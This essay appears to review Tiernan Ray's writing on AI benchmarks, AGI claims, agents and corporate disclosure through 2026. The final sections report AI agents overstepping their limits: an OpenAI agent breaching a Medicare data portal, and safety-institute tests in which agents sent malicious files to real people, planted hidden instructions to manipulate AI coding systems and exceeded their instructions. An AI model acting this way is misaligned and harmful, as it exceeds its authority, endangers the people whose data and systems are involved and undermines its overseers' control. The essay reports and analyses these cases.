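Optimists often accuse sceptics of counting low scores against AI and explaining away high ones, or of raising the standard once AI meets it. Ray is open to some of this criticism. In 2019 he treated a bad exam result as evidence about AI's abilities, and in 2025 he treated a long run of good results as evidence that the exams were flawed.

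A model that passes a test may have reasoned its way to the answer, encountered the question in training, or found a shortcut. Ruder points out that most popular benchmarks are on the web, where companies collect their training text. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues found models using "surface-level 'shortcuts'" on puzzles designed to test reasoning, according to Quanta Magazine.

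This is a good reply, but failures can have several explanations too. DeepMind's network struggled partly with the wording of its exam, and the Arizona State models sometimes had to use a symbol they had never seen explained. A sceptic who looks for explanations other than reasoning for every high score should look just as hard for explanations other than a lack of reasoning for low ones. In both cases, it is best to change the test so that the explanations predict different results. For example, new questions rule out memory, and rephrased questions show whether the wording was the problem.

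GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's earlier tests, show how much the software used to run a model can affect its score. The model has to explore an unfamiliar game-like environment and work out the goal without written instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. A critic who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model couldn't solve over a third of the test, when the main problem was that its reasoning wasn't being preserved. The gap is also evidence that the stored reasoning helps the model solve the test, whether or not the words accurately describe how it does so. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still cautions that saturating the test doesn't prove AGI, as Chollet did with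 o3.

### Proofs and easy questions in 2026

Open mathematical problems rule out memorization, the simplest explanation for a pass, because they have no published solutions. Checking the proof with a program such as Lean, which verifies every logical step, also rules out a lucky guess or a convincing but faulty proof.

AI systems have passed this test many times. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about points in a plane. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions or partial progress on 372 problems, and about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). On the same day OpenAI released a machine-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on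 the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

This is very hard to reconcile with the claim that AI doesn't reason at all. Kambhampati suspects that reasoning models mostly do something like "approximate retrieval", combining steps that resemble their training data. He may be right about the mechanism, but if the result is a long, correct and original argument, then either this kind of retrieval can amount to reasoning or the word "reasoning" no longer describes what mathematicians produce. The Arizona State researchers' hypothesis, that success depends on similarity to the training data, could still hold if new proofs resemble old ones in some deep way. Testing it would require measuring that similarity before seeing whether the model succeeds.

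The proofs are evidence of what AI can do at its best, but they don't show that it is reliable. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 problems and made progress on those 372, so it fell short on roughly nine in ten. The problems were very hard, and no human mathematician could come close to that record, but the successes alone make the model look more reliable than it was.

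Ray's question about seven ones concerned a powerful system getting something easy wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested for such failures systematically, with 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly different versions of a question. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, which is a different weakness from the one DeepMind found in 2019.

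## Artificial general intelligence, agents and risk

### Why people might stop asking

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, Ray suggested that most people would soon lose interest in whether machines can think, regardless of how the machines did on tests. His essay *AI's true goal may no longer be intelligence* begins with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who posed the question in 1950. Ray writes that the question guided AI researchers for a couple of generations, and then AI became useful. DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict how proteins fold, and GPT-3 could answer queries from a company's customers. Users can judge these programs by their results, and Ray says that nobody in industrial AI seems to care whether the programs are intelligent.

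Sceptics used to respond to every achievement in AI by saying that it wasn't really intelligence, which Ray says the historian Pamela McCorduck called "moving the goalposts". A critic might say that chess takes intelligence, then decide after a computer wins that it only takes calculation. By 2022, Ray thought, people were instead casually calling anything labelled AI intelligent. The claims about LaMDA were one of his examples. Turing had predicted something similar, that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted.

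Ray argues that people can ignore the question of what intelligence is and still see intelligence everywhere, because once few of them sincerely want an answer, the word can be used for other purposes. He cites a Fast Company article by Michael Hochberg, a computer industry executive, and Robert Spalding, a retired Air Force general. They wrote that AI "convincingly replicates the unique capabilities of the human mind", and warned that it could become the ultimate propaganda tool because it can tailor what every citizen sees. Ray calls their claims about AI programs "wildly exaggerated".

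He was right about that, since GPT-3 came nowhere near replicating a human mind. But he never answers the warning itself. A program can write a different political message for each of a million voters without being good at anything else, so Hochberg and Spalding could be right about propaganda even if they were wrong about the mind.

Ray contrasts Hochberg and Spalding with LeCun and Marcus, whom he had recently interviewed. LeCun worried that deep learning, on its current course, would never give machines the common sense to plan, and that they would break down in use as a result. He thought fully self-driving cars might be possible anyway, but said "you're going to have to engineer the hell out of it". Marcus didn't want to quibble over the word "intelligence" and focused on the ability to adapt, which he said machines lacked. Their claims are better to argue about than Hochberg and Spalding's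 because engineers can test them, for example by checking whether a car copes with a road it has never seen. But both men were critics of the methods then in use, so Ray's essay has no example of a careful optimist.

### Gato

Ray had reported on a more careful optimism five months earlier, in *DeepMind's 'Gato' is mediocre, so why did they build it?* (2022). Gato was a single neural network that could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It worked much like a language model. DeepMind's engineers turned words, images, button presses and arm movements into tokens, put them in one sequence, and trained the network to predict the next token. They counted only its errors on text and actions, so it didn't have to predict the pictures. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* explains that Gato uses the context to determine what kind of token to produce. A question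 is likely to be followed by a word, and a camera image of blocks by an arm movement.

Ray wrote that Gato did "a so-so job" at many things. It controlled a robot arm better than a specialised program did, but its captions were often poor, its conversation was sometimes nonsensical, and most specialised programs beat it at Atari games.

Ray also explains fairly why DeepMind built Gato. Scott Reed and colleagues, who built it, expected general programs to overtake specialised ones as computing power grew. They tested three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and the average score rose with size. Even the largest had less than a hundredth as many weights as LaMDA, because a bigger network would have responded too slowly to control the robot arm.

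DeepMind's own researchers disagreed about whether scaling would lead to general AI. According to The Decoder, Nando de Freitas thought the company would get there if it could solve the remaining problems of scaling. Murray Shanahan wrote, "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," but saw little evidence for it in Gato. Scores from three sizes of network can show an upward trend, but not how far it will continue.

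Ray doesn't take a side on that. He ends more kindly than his headline, saying Gato could be considered an important step towards solving robotics, which he calls AI's most difficult problem. His article is also a reminder that a program can attempt many kinds of tasks and do them poorly. AGI needs both range and skill, and no program had both in 2022.

### The AGI declarations of 2026

Ray's main comment on AGI in the October essay is that most scholars would agree it is by no means close, "if it even makes sense as a term". These two doubts conflict, because nobody can judge how far away AGI is if nobody can define it. Ray doesn't define the term himself.

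In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived. Ray had expected in his essay that fewer and fewer people might ask whether AI is intelligent, and that now looks wrong. His suspicion that the word serves other agendas is more plausible, since Brockman's company sells AI models and Huang's sells the chips that run them. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make it false.

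The AGI Society's evaluation of such claims includes results that both sides could use. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was almost perfect, but the model did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support claims of AGI if the test is novel research, as OpenAI pictures it. The best models still fail to meet Fortune's definition, which covers every human cognitive ability, because they misread pictures that most people find easy.

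These opposite answers are good evidence for Ray's doubt about the term, but not for his other doubt. "By no means close" was true in 2022 under either definition, but by late 2026 it was false under OpenAI's.

It is fair to accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts only if they have added a requirement for AGI that they didn't start with. Someone who said in 2022 that AGI would mean original research, and who now also wants perfect eyesight, has done this. Ray never said what he would accept as AGI, so nobody can accuse him of changing his standard, but nothing could have proved him wrong.

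### How far away are "true" agents?

An agent is an AI program that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems. ZDNET's *True agentic AI is years away* sets a higher standard for agents. The article dates from about December 2025 and circulates without a byline. Ray probably wrote it, though the evidence is weak. It refers to researchers as "Cheng and team", much as Ray writes "Reed and team" in the Gato article.

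According to the article, a true agent works towards broad goals over long periods, uses tools, constantly stores and retrieves information, and sets new goals and strategies from scratch. The author calls the last of these the biggest challenge. Microsoft's best-known "agent", by comparison, is "simply a way to automatically generate a Word document".

Ray thinks agents lack two things, and the first is enough reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, predicts the reward each will bring, and gradually develops a policy, or way of choosing actions, that earns more reward. An agent that handles refunds might gain points for solving a customer's problem and lose them for paying twice. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go through reinforcement learning. Ray mistakenly says it formulated the rules of these games from scratch, when in fact DeepMind gave it the rules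 and it taught itself how to win. This difference supports his argument, because nobody can write down complete rules for customer service, so an agent there has a harder job than AlphaZero had.

Researchers were already using reinforcement learning to improve AI agents. Mingyue Cheng and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China built Agent-R1, which adds an orchestrator to a language model. The orchestrator monitors what happens when the model uses a tool, then updates the rewards and the policy. DeepMind's DiscoRL went further and invented its own reinforcement learning methods, but DeepMind had shown it working on Atari games, and Ray asks whether it could handle insurance claims.

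The other missing element is memory. A language model works from its context window, the text it can take into account at once, but on a long project it may also need what it learned last week or on another job. Ray used ChatGPT for several days to draw up a business plan and found that it put incorrect variables into the calculations. Yuyang Hu and colleagues at the National University of Singapore suggest that agents will eventually use reinforcement learning to learn what to store and when to retrieve it. Ray points out that this is circular, because better reinforcement learning also needs better memory.

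Ray thinks another five years is an optimistic estimate for reliable agents, because five years passed between Google's introduction of the Transformer in 2017 and the appearance of ChatGPT in 2022. This is weak evidence for the forecast, since there is no obvious reason why the second advance should take as long as the first.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models were reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

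These results are evidence against several of the article's claims. The author wrote that bots "are limited to chat interactions", but models could already finish some hour-long software tasks nine months earlier. The author also cited a Stanford report in which the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32 hours. METR now finds that models usually do at least as well on coding and optimisation as the skilled people it tested.

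But the author's forecast was for *reliable* agents, and a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work. This is a simplification, but it gives the chance of finishing a task of t hours as:

chance of success = 2^(−t/27)

On this assumption, an agent that must succeed 99% of the time can only handle tasks of up to about 23 minutes. That may be fine for a programmer who checks the result, but it would be much less useful to an insurer that wants agents to run its claims department unsupervised.

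Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an agent. If an agent is a program that carries out a long assignment with tools, then agents arrived in software about four years earlier than forecast. If an agent must also set its own goals, METR's results don't show whether agents have arrived, because METR assigns the tasks. It's unclear why a business would want an agent to set its own goals, though, since a company that asks an agent to pay its invoices wouldn't want it to come up with a new goal.

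### Secrecy and disclosure

ZDNET's articles on the dangers of AI often concentrate on what companies keep secret. *With GPT-4, OpenAI opts for secrecy versus disclosure* (2023), unsigned in this copy and written in the week of GPT-4's release, calls the model "a complete enigma". OpenAI's 98-page technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons. It had disclosed more about earlier models. It published a diagram of GPT-1's design in 2018, described how it had modified that design for GPT-2, and gave technical specifications for GPT-3 even though people could only use the program through a cloud service.

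"Complete enigma" is a bit strong, since OpenAI did say that GPT-4 was a Transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. The article says a casual observer could have guessed that. A follow-up that October, *There's big risk in not knowing what OpenAI is building* (2023), calls the secrecy "a major ethical issue" because nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft knew what was happening inside the system.

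The 2023 article doesn't really address OpenAI's safety argument, which has some merit because detailed instructions for building a powerful model help careless developers as much as careful ones. But a company can publish what went wrong in its safety tests without including those instructions, and someone deciding whether to trust a model would usually learn more from the tests than from the number of weights.

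Ray wrote about this more practical kind of disclosure in his February 2026 article, *AI agents are fast, loose and out of control, MIT study finds*. The article covers *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents by Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge and colleagues at MIT and five other universities. They recorded what was publicly known about each agent under six headings, including autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety.

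They found that developers often published nothing about risks or outside testing. Most agents didn't tell people by default that they were AI. Twelve of the 30 either had no way to monitor usage or only notified users who had reached their limit. For many business agents, public information didn't show whether a customer could follow what the program did at each step.

Staufer's team gave the companies four weeks to comment. About a quarter replied, and only three of the 30 offered substantive comments.

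The survey also covers three products in detail. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one that cryptographically signed its requests to websites, which helps sites trace the agent's actions. Perplexity's Comet browser had no published safety evaluations of its behaviour as an agent, and Amazon has sued Perplexity, saying that Comet presents itself to servers as a human. HubSpot, which makes business software, had many compliance certificates for its Breeze agents. It said that a security firm had tested the agents, but it didn't publish the methods or results.

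Ray calls agents "something of a security nightmare", and in places he goes beyond the evidence. He writes that some tools "offer no way to stop a given agent from running". Staufer and colleagues wrote that four products, including IBM's watsonx and Alibaba's MobileAgent, "lack documented stop options". A product may have a stop button that its manual doesn't mention. The researchers worked mainly from public documents and opened accounts with only some of the systems to check how they worked, as Ray reports later in the article.

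The headline has the same problem, and so does Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online*. The survey shows that developers disclose little about how they control their agents, but not that the agents are out of control. The finding is still serious, because a hospital or a bank can't rely on a stop button that it has no reason to think exists.

Ray is clearest about risk in his conclusion. He writes that agents are "tools created and distributed by humans", so the companies that make them are responsible for documenting them, auditing them and providing controls. If companies don't do this, he expects regulation. His argument doesn't depend on whether an agent is intelligent, so it avoids the trouble he had with AGI.

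### Harm without an answer about intelligence

Ray noted that the survey didn't look at actual incidents, so the full impact of the gaps was still unknown. A serious incident occurred four months later, in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Australian government only heard about it in September, which supports Ray's emphasis on disclosure.

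That agent did something it shouldn't have, whether or not it was intelligent. This is the main weakness in using doubts about AGI to play down the dangers of AI. Hochberg and Spalding's propaganda program wouldn't need a human mind, and an agent can get into a health database without one.

Calling agents "tools" can also make them sound more predictable than they are. Scientific American describes tests by AISI, a government AI safety institute, in which agents contacted real people with malicious files and planted hidden instructions to manipulate AI coding systems. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, and some of the prompts were faulty, so ordinary users shouldn't expect the same behaviour. But some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Ray can still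 hold the developers responsible for such a program, but controlling it takes more than good documentation because the developers may not know in advance what it will do.

In the Gato article, Ray treated hype as a safety problem. He warned that a program with many skills may look humanly adaptable to a layperson, and that this "may be a dangerous misperception" because people could trust the program when it is malfunctioning. ZDNET's *Ethics of AI*, a long feature that may or may not be Ray's, includes the broader judgement that AI's present risks "arguably outweigh the benefits", although the potential benefits are large and worth pursuing.

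Ray doesn't discuss whether AI could cause human extinction in the 2022 essay or in his articles on Gato and the agent survey. The unsigned articles on GPT-4 and true agents don't discuss it either. Readers can't infer his view of extinction risk from his doubts about AGI.
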